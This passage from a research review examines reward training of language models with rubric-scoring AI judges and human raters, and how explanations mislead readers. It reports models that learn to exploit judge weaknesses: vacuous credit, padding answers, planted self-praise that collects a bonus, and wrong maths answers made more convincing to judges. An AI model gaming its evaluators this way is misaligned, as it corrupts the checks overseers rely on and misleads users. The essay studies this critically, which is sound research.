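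In another 35% of cases, the judge credited something the answer only implied. For example, it might treat "by-products accumulated on the catalyst" as an explanation that fewer active sites were free. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related concept in place of the right one or, more often, any statement on the right topic. It might, for instance, count a general remark about catalyst stability as a claim that metal had leached.

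The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind of error were nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. The model therefore seems to have exploited weaknesses the judges had from the start.

*MetaRubric* (2026) describes a more extreme error, "vacuous credit", in which a judge gives a high mark for content that is entirely absent. In its experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model's rewards rose during training on HealthBench, while stricter judges found that it met less of the rubric. This happened whether the training judge was GPT-4o-mini or the newer GPT-5.4-mini.

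These errors resemble some habits of human readers. Someone following a smooth causal story may fill in a missing step without noticing, and the novices who were impressed by irrelevant neuroscience may have been responding to its topic. This resemblance is an inference, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether people make the same errors on the same answers. The tasks also differ, since the judges decided whether an answer contained something, while people in the human experiments rated how good an explanation was.

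### When the judge applies the rubric correctly

Mahmoud and colleagues then compared the medical model trained with the strong judge against the original model on 500 questions. When the three panel models had the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

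| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

On the scale for factual correctness, a 5 meant one or two incorrect claims and a 3 meant three or four, so training added perhaps one error to a typical answer. Training also nearly tripled the length of answers, from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Among answers to the same question, those that met more of the rubric tended to contain more claims and more incorrect claims, but the proportion that were incorrect hardly changed. Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasive models may have become less accurate for a similar reason.

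The rubrics encourage long answers. Across 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight goes to what Mahmoud and colleagues call presence-based criteria, which give credit for including something. Only 8.6% goes to criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content, and less than half of that concerns whether the answer's claims are correct. During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, which rose from 26% to 60%. A model can add these without learning any medicine, just as it could add "further experiments are needed" to any explanation of a slow reaction.

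Many presence-based criteria do encourage true statements. One gives credit for correctly stating that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, and the model met 34% of such specific criteria after training, up from 21%. But adding a false statement to the true one usually doesn't lower the score. Even if the rubric writer knew that metal had leached from the catalyst, a model could earn the credit for naming leaching by asserting all three causes in turn.

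The original model could already produce much of what the rubrics required. When Mahmoud and colleagues showed it the medical criteria along with each question, the panel gave its answers an average score of 0.75. This was about twice the best score achieved by training with the weak judge when the model was not shown the criteria. Much of the training may therefore have taught the model to guess what a rubric's author wanted, and a longer answer can include more guesses.

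In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern using the same original model and question sets but a different training judge. When GPT-5.4 compared answers without a rubric, those from the model given standard rubric training beat the original's on only 3.1% of medical questions and 38.6% of science questions. On the medical questions, the share of presence-based criteria met rose by 15.0 points, while the share of other criteria met fell by 3.2 points.

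Mahmoud and colleagues had shown only an association between presence-based criteria and longer, less accurate answers. Ryu and colleagues changed the reward, which gives useful evidence about the cause. Raising the low weight on errors lifted the medical win rate only from 3.1% to 8.5%. Rewarding both rubric coverage and the share of sentences that were necessary and correct lifted it to 68.0%. The lack of a check on each sentence may therefore matter more than the balance of weights.

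These win rates depend heavily on the instructions given to the comparing judge. Mahmoud and colleagues told their judges to count false claims and to mark down long lists that contained several errors. These instructions are sensible, but they also describe the trained model's faults. Ryu and colleagues used the same instructions, then had some of their models judged again under a different set. One model, trained with extra criteria against unwanted content, beat the original on 20.7% of medical questions under the first set and 88.6% under the second. Ryu and colleagues did not repeat the comparison for standard rubric training, so the 78.4% preference for the original model could also shrink or reverse under the second set. The evidence for a loss of accuracy is somewhat stronger, because Mahmoud and colleagues also counted incorrect claims separately, and the count rose.

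The decline was smaller in other conditions. In science, the overall rating fell by 0.31 points with the strong judge and 1.65 with the weak one. When Mahmoud and colleagues tested the medical model on HealthBench questions, factual correctness fell by 0.42 points, about half as much as on their own questions.

### Planting a known bias

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to trace a bad answer to any one of them. Wang and colleagues, who split a judge's score into quality, bias and noise, therefore planted one bias at a time. One judge scored each answer against the rubric. A second checked only for a planted feature and added 0.5 to the reward if it was present. The feature was a particular word, a fixed layout, a blessing, or the model's praise of its own answer. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each bias on HealthBench and on a set of instruction-following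 tasks.

In six of the eight set-ups, the model learned to collect the bonus, and its total reward kept rising while its rubric score levelled off or fell. This began between steps 68 and 478, depending on the set-up. In five of the six, the share of answers with the planted feature then rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The exception was the fixed layout, which the model could produce only 66% of the time even when Wang and colleagues asked for it directly.

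Training with the rubric judge alone raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. When self-praise also earned a bonus, the score fell to 36.1. Self-praise was the slowest of the successful biases to emerge on HealthBench, at step 460, but it did the most damage. A developer who saw nothing wrong in the first 400 steps would have had little reason to expect this.

A general test marked by an AI judge could also have missed the problem. The model that learned self-praise on the instruction-following tasks fell from 31.7 to 23.7 on a strict instruction-following test. But on Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares answers, it scored 10.5, against 10.3 for the original model and 8.5 for the model trained without a planted bias. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge gave higher scores for the same habits.

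The results show that a preference unrelated to the task can undo the benefit of training. They do not show how strongly ordinary judges favour self-praise, because the researchers chose the biases and the size of the bonus. In a mechanism explanation, the equivalent of self-praise might be a sentence such as "This account is fully consistent with all the data", which a model can attach to any cause.

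### AI judges on questions with known answers

None of these rubric experiments had an answer key, so the evidence about accuracy comes from other AI models. School maths problems have answer keys, but the judges in the maths experiments didn't use rubrics.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model using its own verdicts on its answers as the reward. On 1,319 test problems, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. The share of wrong answers the judge accepted rose from 65% to 91%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by about three points and the judge did not become more lenient.

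The wrong answers also became more convincing to other judges. Zhou used a panel of three models from different families, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed. The panel accepted 44% of wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards, even though only one of the three models had been the judge in training. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of much stronger models, but these too could miss the same errors as the training judge, in which case Mahmoud and colleagues' figures would understate the problem.

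Accuracy was so low because Zhou made the model answer without first working through the problem. When the model could show its working, about 84% of its answers were correct, and the judge's acceptance rate exceeded accuracy by only about nine percentage points. That gap can never be larger than the share of answers that are wrong, so a model that is nearly always right can mislead its judge only rarely. For questions about unknown mechanisms, nobody can tell in advance how large the gap could be.

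Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, paired two even smaller models with a range of judges. Acceptance rose in all 11 pairings where it was recorded, but average accuracy never rose by more than 4 percentage points in any of the 12 pairings, and it fell sharply with the weakest judges. Rewarding correct answers raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points but produced no clear gain in the smaller one, so the choice of judge cannot fully explain the smaller model's poor results. Late in training, the strongest judge accepted about half of the wrong answers, while the others accepted between 76% and 99%.

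The strongest judge accepted one answer that correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. A more careful judge could have caught this by adding the three numbers, but there is no such simple check with a rate curve.

### Training models to write research plans

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, applied rubric training to a task closer to research. They had AI models extract a research goal from each of several thousand published papers, along with ten criteria for a good plan. The model in training, which had 30 billion parameters, saw only the goal. A frozen copy of the same model marked the plan using the criteria and a reference solution. A criterion counted as met only if the relevant part of the plan also followed seven general guidelines, such as being specific,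 well justified and no more costly than necessary. The reward was

reward = criteria met / total criteria − penalty

where the penalty was 1 if the plan was longer than 750 words or had the wrong format, and 0 otherwise.

Goel and colleagues then asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare plans from the original and trained models for 100 research goals, with three experts for each goal. The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons and rated its plans 7.89 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.31 for the original's. When all three experts agreed, they chose the trained model's plan 31 times and the original's twice. The trained model did better on meeting the stated requirements (77.1%) and soundness (72.5%), but worse on clarity (43.7%) and feasibility (36.4%).

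The low rating for feasibility matches a weakness in the judge. As training went on, the judge gave the plans higher marks for cost and effort efficiency, while Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger model not used in the training, gave them lower ones. After about step 120, the two models' overall marks also began to diverge. Later plans contained more superfluous details, which Goel and colleagues suspect were fooling the judge, so they gave the experts plans from step 100. The 70% preference therefore doesn't cover the later plans, which showed the clearest signs of over-optimisation.

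Stopping early may partly explain why this result is so much better than Mahmoud and colleagues'. The word limit also prevented the model from earning credit by writing more, and the guidelines made the judge look for faults in each part of a plan. In a test with a smaller model, training without the guidelines reduced the share of criteria met from 29.7% to 19.8%. But Claude 4 Sonnet marked the results using the same guidelines, which favoured the model trained with them.

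Some of the credit may have come from restating the goal. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *PaperGym* that when the goal and the criteria come from the same part of a paper, a model can earn credit by paraphrasing the goal. They estimate that between 12% and 34% of the criteria in existing data sets can be met this way. For example, one of Goel and colleagues' sample goals asks for a "fully automated" framework, and its first criterion is that the framework is fully automated.

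An expert can judge much of a research plan from its text, including whether it has a control and considers rival hypotheses. A plan to test the liquid for metal would deserve credit even if the test found none, but an explanation that blamed leaching would not. Good results for plans may therefore not carry over to mechanism explanations.

Even for plans, the experts' preference does not show that the plans work, because Goel and colleagues did not carry any of them out. In 73.4% of comparisons, the experts predicted that the trained model's plan would lead to better research outcomes.

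## Rating studies in which the right answer is known

Wen and colleagues compared the same model before and after training for approval. Most researchers who study how people respond to AI explanations use only finished models. They attach explanations to answers they know to be right or wrong, and ask people to judge them. These studies can show whether people accept false explanations, but not whether approval training made the explanations more convincing.

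The task given to raters also matters. Researchers can count the wrong answers people accept if the task is to decide whether an answer is right. If people instead rate an explanation's coherence, a high rating for a wrong answer isn't necessarily a mistake, since a false explanation can be coherent. In most of the studies with experts, the experts rate only quality.

### Problems that participants could not check

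In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 high-school graduates hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from the entrance examination for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The researchers wanted participants who could follow an explanation but not solve the problem, which is roughly the position of a reviewer who has only the rate curve. Each participant saw eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, judged whether each was right, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

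The participants were in five groups of 25. One group saw only the problems and answers. Another also saw a one-sided explanation by a different model, DeepSeek V3, instructed to explain why the answer was correct whether or not it was. A third saw arguments by DeepSeek V3 for and against the answer. A fourth saw R1's reasoning trace, the text it generated before answering, and the fifth saw a summary of that trace.

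| Shown with the answer | All answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (false positive rate) | Accepted answers that were wrong ("false trust") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 66.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
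| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |

Palod and colleagues' main measure, "false trust", is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Because half of all the answers were wrong, it converts to the false positive rate as follows:

false positive rate = share of answers accepted × false trust / 0.5

False trust for the one-sided explanation is 0.660 × 0.439 / 0.5, or 58%. The false positive rate is the better measure of how misleading an explanation is, because false trust also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If R1 had been right 90% of the time and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates, false trust for the one-sided explanation would have been 8%.

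People accepted 66.0% of answers with a one-sided explanation, compared with 57.3% of answers shown alone. Palod and colleagues conclude that such explanations are "persuasive but not informative". Their figures support a milder conclusion, because the one-sided explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 percentage points and of wrong answers by only 3.8, so most of the extra acceptances were of right answers. They also write that explanations and traces significantly increased false trust, but the group without any explanation did worst on that measure. They attribute this to the participants' limited knowledge, which gave them little basis for judging an answer shown alone.

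Participants who read arguments for and against each answer had the lowest false positive rate and judged 60.4% of answers correctly, compared with 53.8% for those who saw only the answers. Those who read the reasoning trace also judged 60.4% correctly, but they improved by accepting more right answers, not by rejecting more wrong ones. The better format depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A chemist about to redesign a reactor based on an explanation would probably prefer the format with the lower false positive rate.

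Any of these differences could be due to chance. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so two false positive rates would have to differ by about 14 points to make chance an unlikely explanation, and the largest difference in the table is 11 points.

The case against one-sided explanations is stronger for the problems that participants said they could not solve. People who saw only the answer judged 46.7% of these correctly. The one-sided explanation raised this to 51.2%, which is about chance, while the other three kinds of text raised it to between 56.7% and 58.9%. These samples are smaller still, but they come closest to the case of a reviewer who has no independent way to check a mechanism.

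The arguments against an answer helped, which is a little surprising because some were weak. In one example, R1 had solved an integral correctly, and the case against its answer was mostly a list of slips that someone might make, such as getting −1 instead of 1 in an intermediate step. A similar list for the catalyst could be more useful, since it could include leaching as a rival cause.

### The explanation that people found most helpful

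Palod and colleagues also asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. A developer might ask reviewers a similar question to collect training data. Participants said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, 72.4% of the arguments for and against, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the reasoning traces.

The one-sided explanations could not have deserved these ratings, because DeepSeek V3 had seen only the problem and R1's answer, not how R1 reached it. A developer who used the ratings as a reward would favour the one-sided explanations, even though that condition had the highest false positive rate of the five.

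For reasoning traces, participants' verdicts were less accurate when they rated the trace helpful. When they called the trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of answers, and 55.8% of their verdicts were correct. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% of answers, and 66.7% of their verdicts were correct. This doesn't prove that helpful-sounding traces misled them. They judged the answer before they rated the trace, so some may have called it helpful because they had already decided to believe the answer. For the arguments for and against, verdicts were more accurate when participants found the explanation helpful.

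Palod and colleagues suspect that the one-sided explanations were persuasive because developers had trained the model with RLHF to satisfy users. They did not compare versions of the model with and without that training, and a simpler explanation is that they had told the model to argue for the answer.

### Longer and more confident explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can tell from an explanation whether an answer is right. Their 301 participants read answers by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o to exam-style or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. For each participant, the researchers calculated the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. This measure is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for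 perfect judgment.

Participants who saw the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60. Steyvers and colleagues measured the models' own confidence from the probabilities the models assigned to their answers, and it scored between 0.75 and 0.78. So those probabilities contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but participants got little of it from the explanations.

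In a further experiment with 179 of the participants, the researchers varied the explanations' wording and length. Each explanation began by stating that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. It then gave a long justification (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words) or none. People trusted an explanation more when its wording was more confident, and also the longer the justification was. But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 at this with long justifications and 0.57 with none.

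Both scores are low partly because of the design. The researchers assigned confident or doubtful wording without regard to whether the answer was right, so people who reasonably relied on the wording would often have been misled. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's own confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Long justifications also contain more reasons than short ones, so the experiment cannot show whether people preferred length or apparent thoroughness. Training a model on either preference would encourage longer answers. The answers of Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model nearly tripled in length under rubric training, and these results suggest that human reviewers might not have objected.

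Models can also make a particular wrong answer more believable on request. Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, chose the second-best answer to each of 500 commonsense questions and told models to convince readers that it was definitely correct. Online workers rated how convincing the answer was before and after reading the explanation, choosing 1, 3 or 5. The average rose from 2.96 to 3.53 with GPT-4's explanations, from 3.66 to 3.72 with Claude's and from 3.74 to 3.84 with GPT-3.5's. GPT-4's larger gain is weak evidence of greater skill, because its raters gave much lower ratings than the others before reading any explanation. The 4.68 out of 5 they gave its explanations for factual correctness is more informative. An explanation can contain almost no false statements and still support a wrong answer by selecting which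 true ones to include.

*Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) extends this to AI judges. It collected 3,000 ratings from people and 13,600 from language models on the plausibility of 200 answers to commonsense questions. Both people and models changed their ratings after reading arguments for or against an answer, and the arguments could push people towards implausible answers. The questions required no special training, so people could check the arguments against what they already knew. A reviewer who knows little about catalysts is less able to check an explanation of how one works, and so is easier to mislead.

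### When explanations help people catch errors

The best evidence that explanations can do the opposite comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), by Cohen, Feng and colleagues. They gave 80 university students ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. ChatGPT-5 had answered six correctly and four wrongly. All four groups of 20 students saw ChatGPT-5's answers. One group also saw its explanations, another saw explanations written by people, and a third saw its stated probability for each option.

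| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | All questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanations written by people | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| AI explanations | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The AI explanations made students more likely to follow good advice and more likely to correct bad advice. Only the students who received these explanations did better than the AI alone, which was right 60% of the time. Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic for the differences in accuracy and in recovery from errors, so one is probably a copying mistake. But each group had 80 opportunities to correct the AI, and a 20-point gain over that many is larger than chance would usually produce.

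The reason may be that Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 to explain how each option related to the question, rather than to defend the one it had chosen. A student could then read a short account of the right answer even when the AI had picked another. These explanations are more like the arguments for and against in Palod and colleagues' experiment than like their one-sided explanation.

Cohen and colleagues' other experiments fit this reading. The researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to explain only its preferred answer to visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern. In one experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation or a heat map of the image regions that had influenced the AI. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after they saw the answer, and 48.8% after they saw the explanation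 or heat map. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer, but rose when they saw the explanation or heat map.

In another experiment, with 20 students in each group, those who read Claude's explanations found the right answer in 16.2% of the cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities. The differences between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance. Cohen and colleagues suggest that words suit verbal problems better than visual ones. Their experiments cannot show whether the model, the task or the instructions mattered, because all three changed together.

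An LSAT question also contains everything a reader needs to answer it, so a student who reads that an option contradicts the passage can check the passage. A reviewer who has only the rate curve cannot tell which of the three causes produced the slowdown. An explanation that covers all three could at most help the reviewer suspend judgment, which would still be better than accepting the wrong cause.

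Other recent experiments had results between these and Palod and colleagues'. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested whether explanations help people follow good AI advice and override bad advice. The explanations improved people's decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These results provide no evidence that the explanations helped people notice errors.

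*Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment, tested explanations that picked out relevant parts of the evidence and described how they affected the AI's verdict. People relied on wrong advice no more with these explanations than with none. In earlier fact-checking studies, general summaries had misled people more easily. Pointing to evidence gives readers something to check, provided they can see that evidence.

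### Doctors reading X-rays

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, tested whether people with relevant training accept false advice. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant examined 80 X-rays, each with an AI suggestion such as "pneumonia", and said whether the finding was present. The suggestions were right 70% of the time. Each suggestion appeared alone, with a written explanation, with a heat map of the regions that had influenced the AI, or with both.

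The written explanations made participants rely on the AI too much, even though they could see the X-ray. Adding the heat map reduced this overreliance. Kayser and colleagues suggest that the two forms complement each other, and a heat map at least directs the reader back to the image.

Three experienced radiologists had separately rated the factual accuracy of each explanation on a scale from 1 to 7. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, explanations with higher ratings did more harm. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and a highly rated explanation led participants to agree. In another, it wrongly suggested a partly collapsed lung, and a poor explanation helped them notice the mistake. Accurate details can therefore make a false diagnosis more convincing.

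This model had learned to write explanations by imitating radiologists' reports, with no reward for approval. Doctors can evidently over-rely on a fluent explanation even when the model was not trained for approval. To show that approval training increases over-reliance, an experimenter would have to compare models trained that way with a baseline like this one.

### Experts who rated quality

Hou, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing frontier general-purpose large language models in biomedical tasks*, asked four medical experts to rate explanations for wrong answers. The experts worked in pairs, and each pair rated the explanations for its own set of 99 questions that GPT-5 and GPT-4o had got wrong according to the answer key. They did not know which model had written each one. On a scale from 1 (illogical) to 5 (highly coherent), GPT-5's explanations averaged 3.38 and GPT-4o's 2.93.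 Agreement between the experts was high, at 0.83 to 0.94 on a measure where 1 is perfect.

The experts could see the correct answers, so their ratings measured the quality of the explanations, not whether the experts would accept a falsehood. The ratings show that an expert can know an answer is wrong and still find the explanation fairly coherent. Newer models may argue better for their mistakes, which would be worrying, but some of the GPT-5 answers marked wrong may have been right. The experts sometimes preferred its answer to the official one, as when it diagnosed liver injury caused by starvation and the answer key listed only raised liver enzymes. The two models also differ in much more than their approval training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of that training.

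*Orthodontic Biomechanical Reasoning with Multimodal Language Models* (Arısan, Genç and Duran, 2025) gives some reason to doubt that an expert who rates several qualities separately will notice when a fluent explanation rests on a mistake. Five models described the forces at work in 56 photographs of teeth with braces or other appliances. Three orthodontists, who did not know which model had written each description, scored it from 1 to 5 on observation, clinical interpretation, biomechanics and whether the model's stated confidence was appropriate. The best model, GPT-o3, averaged 3.34 and the worst, Grok, averaged 1.94. Agreement between the orthodontists was between 0.79 and 0.80 on each scale.

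Arısan and colleagues then used factor analysis, which looks for hidden variables behind scores that rise and fall together. A single factor accounted for most of the variation on all four scales, with loadings between 0.87 and 0.99, where 1 would mean that a scale measured only that factor. They take this to mean that the experts shared a way of interpreting the cases. The experts may also have formed one overall impression and let it influence every score, which psychologists call a halo effect. In that case, a polished explanation could score higher on biomechanics than its content justified.

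It is just as possible that descriptions weak in one quality really were weak in the others. A model that overlooks an elastic band will probably also get the forces wrong. The confidence scale doesn't settle the question. A poor description that admitted its uncertainty should have scored well on that scale, but if the poor descriptions were mostly overconfident, they deserved low scores on all four. Whatever the reason, training on all four scores would have given a developer little more information than training on one. The study did not compare the descriptions with an independent answer key or with treatment results, so it too measured only quality.

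Hu, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Language-dependent variation in observed mechanistic performance of web-enabled large language models*, come closest to the subject of mechanism explanations. They asked five models 24 questions about how immune cells protect or damage the linings of the gut, airways and urinary and genital tracts. Each model used web search and answered every question in four languages, giving 480 explanations. Two senior clinicians from a group of 20 scored each explanation from 0 to 4 on six qualities, without knowing which model had written it.

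Kimi K3 averaged 20.65 out of 24 and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol averaged 20.43, while the other three models averaged between 14 and 15. On average, these clinicians did distinguish between qualities, giving the three weaker models about 3 out of 4 for factual accuracy but less than 2 for describing how different cells affect each other. By these ratings, the weaker models mostly named the right parts but described too little of the interactions that make them a mechanism.

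Agreement between the clinicians was moderate overall, at 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. It ranged from 0.86 for the English explanations to 0.31 for those in Simplified Chinese, where two clinicians scoring the same explanation differed by about 5 points on average. A reward based on a single clinician's score of a Chinese explanation would depend heavily on which clinician gave it.

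Hu and colleagues also asked the clinicians to flag any critical error, meaning a claim that reversed or seriously distorted the central causal account. An example would be describing the webs of DNA that some immune cells release as purely protective, when they can also injure tissue. In 960 ratings, the clinicians reported no definite critical errors and marked 54 ratings "uncertain". Hu and colleagues had no separate list of the correct mechanisms to compare the explanations with, so they could not tell whether the explanations contained no such errors or the clinicians missed some.

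## Expert ratings of AI research compared with later results

Hu and colleagues had nothing to check their clinicians' scores against, and the same is true of most expert ratings of AI explanations. It is better to have experts score a study before anyone carries it out and then compare their scores with the results, but this is expensive. According to *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), earlier laboratory studies of AI ideas had each tested only one or two ideas, too few to give a success rate. Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers, who each carried out one idea.

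### Ideas scored before and after the experiments

The ideas came from the group's previous study, in which 49 researchers and an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed new ways of prompting language models, for example to make them less biased or better at mathematics. Expert reviewers scored the written proposals without knowing who or what had produced them.

For the follow-up, each researcher chose some topics and received a randomly selected idea from one of them. Researchers carried out 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas. They could adjust the details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent 103 hours on average, then submitted their code and a four-page paper. A group of 58 expert reviewers, who also did not know where the ideas had come from, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects.

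| Score from 1 to 10 | Human ideas, before and after | AI ideas, before and after | Extra fall for AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91, 4.90 | 5.78, 4.73 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | 4.40, 4.48 | 5.65, 3.90 | 1.84 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83, 4.78 | 6.00, 4.13 | 1.83 |
| Overall | 4.60, 3.97 | 5.38, 3.41 | 1.35 |

The AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures, and each difference is statistically significant. The effectiveness scores matter most here, because the first reviewers had to predict whether a method would work, while the second group could see the results. The first reviewers rated the AI ideas 1.17 points higher than the human ones on effectiveness. After the experiments, the second group rated the AI ideas 0.66 points lower than the human ones.

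That reversal could be due to chance. When Si and colleagues treat every review as independent, the human ideas score significantly higher on most measures, but four or five reviews of the same project are not really independent. When they count each idea once, no difference after the experiments is significant. The AI ideas clearly lost their lead, but it is still unclear whether they were worse than the human ideas.

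The first scores were also a poor guide to which ideas would do well. On most measures, an idea's first score correlated only weakly with its score once there were results. For excitement about AI ideas, the correlation was moderately negative, so the proposals reviewers first rated most exciting tended to be rated less exciting than the others once there were results. With only 24 ideas this is weak evidence, but it should worry anyone who selects the highest-rated outputs for training.

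### Why the AI ideas lost more

Poor execution does not seem to be the reason. The second reviewers gave both groups of projects nearly equal marks for faithfulness to the original idea (6.48 out of 10 for human ideas and 6.42 for AI ideas) and identical marks for code quality. Researchers spent about 19 fewer hours on the AI ideas, however, so a difference in effort may have contributed a little. Regression to the mean is also an unlikely explanation, because Si and colleagues assigned the ideas at random rather than picking those with the highest first scores.

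A better explanation is that the first reviewers often scored proposals assuming they would work. One wrote that an AI's idea for reducing social bias would deserve acceptance at any conference if the experiments succeeded, but that the method might not work at all. Judging how good an idea would be if it were right is close to rating what Lipton calls loveliness. Once the experiments were done, almost all reviewers discussed how well the method had performed. They also noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable measures and high computing costs, which the first reviewers had mostly overlooked.

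Some of the AI proposals' appeal came from the studies they often promised with experts or native speakers, which can be proposed in one sentence but take a researcher weeks to organise. One reviewer was impressed that native speakers of several languages would rate the outputs of a method called "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting". The researcher who ran the project used an AI judge instead, to save time and money, and a later reviewer complained that nobody had checked the outputs by hand. Researchers made the same substitution for six AI ideas and no human ones. This explains only a small part of the fall in ratings, because leaving out all six ideas does not change the conclusions.

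A prompting method can work for reasons its inventor never thought of, or fail because of a badly chosen setting, whereas a mechanism explanation that blames blocked active sites is false if the metal has dissolved. The study still bears on mechanism explanations because the first reviewers were in much the same position as a reviewer who has only the rate curve and a paragraph about blocked sites. They were experts in the right field scoring well-written prose whose main claim depended on an experiment nobody had done, and they overrated the AI's prose more than they overrated other researchers' prose. The experts who predicted better outcomes for plans from Goel and colleagues' rubric-trained model were making the same kind of forecast.

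The study does not show that approval training was to blame, because Si and colleagues used one finished model and did not compare it with a version trained without human preferences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also much less capable than current models, which may have better ideas or may only describe them better. The second set of scores also reflects approval, although from people who could see the results.

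### Hypotheses drawn from scientists' own papers

Si and colleagues suggest fitting a model to the results of past experiments and using its predictions as the reward for training models to produce ideas. However, experimental results are much scarcer than opinions. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected opinions on a very large scale and fitted a reward model to them.

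The researchers started with 121,640 recent preprints (papers posted before peer review), mostly in biology and medicine. An AI model extracted each paper's research question, the background to it, and the authors' own hypotheses. The researchers discarded any background that came too close to giving away the authors' hypothesis. Then 26 language models proposed hypotheses from the question and background alone. The researchers sent each author five AI hypotheses about the author's own paper and asked them to rate how novel each hypothesis was, how feasible it would be to test, how likely it was to be true, and how willing they would be to adopt it. They received 25,139 usable sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists.

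Scientists rated a hypothesis as more probable when it resembled their own. Bao and colleagues turned each text into a list of numbers and measured resemblance as the cosine similarity of the two lists, which has a maximum of 1. For each 0.1 increase in similarity, ratings on a nine-point scale rose by about 0.34 points for probability and 0.23 for feasibility, and fell by 0.32 for novelty. Scientists were also more willing to adopt hypotheses more similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for all three ratings.

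The paper calls a hypothesis's resemblance to the scientist's own the strongest single driver of adoption, but that ranking depends on the units. By its coefficients, scientists' willingness to adopt a hypothesis rose about as much with a one-point increase in their rating of its probability as with a 0.24 increase in its similarity to their own.

The authors' preference for AI hypotheses that resemble their own may be partly vanity, but resemblance may well be a sign of correctness, because the authors had usually done the study. Nobody tested whether any of these hypotheses were true. For example, a chemist may have cleaned a catalyst, seen the rate recover, and concluded in a paper that by-products had blocked the active sites. If an AI model then proposes blocked sites, the chemist will call the proposal probable, with good reason. A second chemist who merely assumed that the sites were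 blocked would give the same rating on much weaker grounds, and the two ratings would be indistinguishable in the survey. If most of the authors' own hypotheses are true, preferring AI hypotheses that agree with them will usually favour the truth.

The way to find out would be to have scientists rate hypotheses before they see their own results and check the ratings afterwards.

The answer also depends on which rating counts as approval. Scientists with more citations were less willing to adopt AI hypotheses, but rated their novelty, feasibility and probability about the same as everyone else did. A developer who trained a model on willingness to adopt would therefore be training it partly on raters' attitudes to AI, or to other people's ideas in general, which have little to do with whether the raters believe the hypothesis.

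### The missing "no effect"

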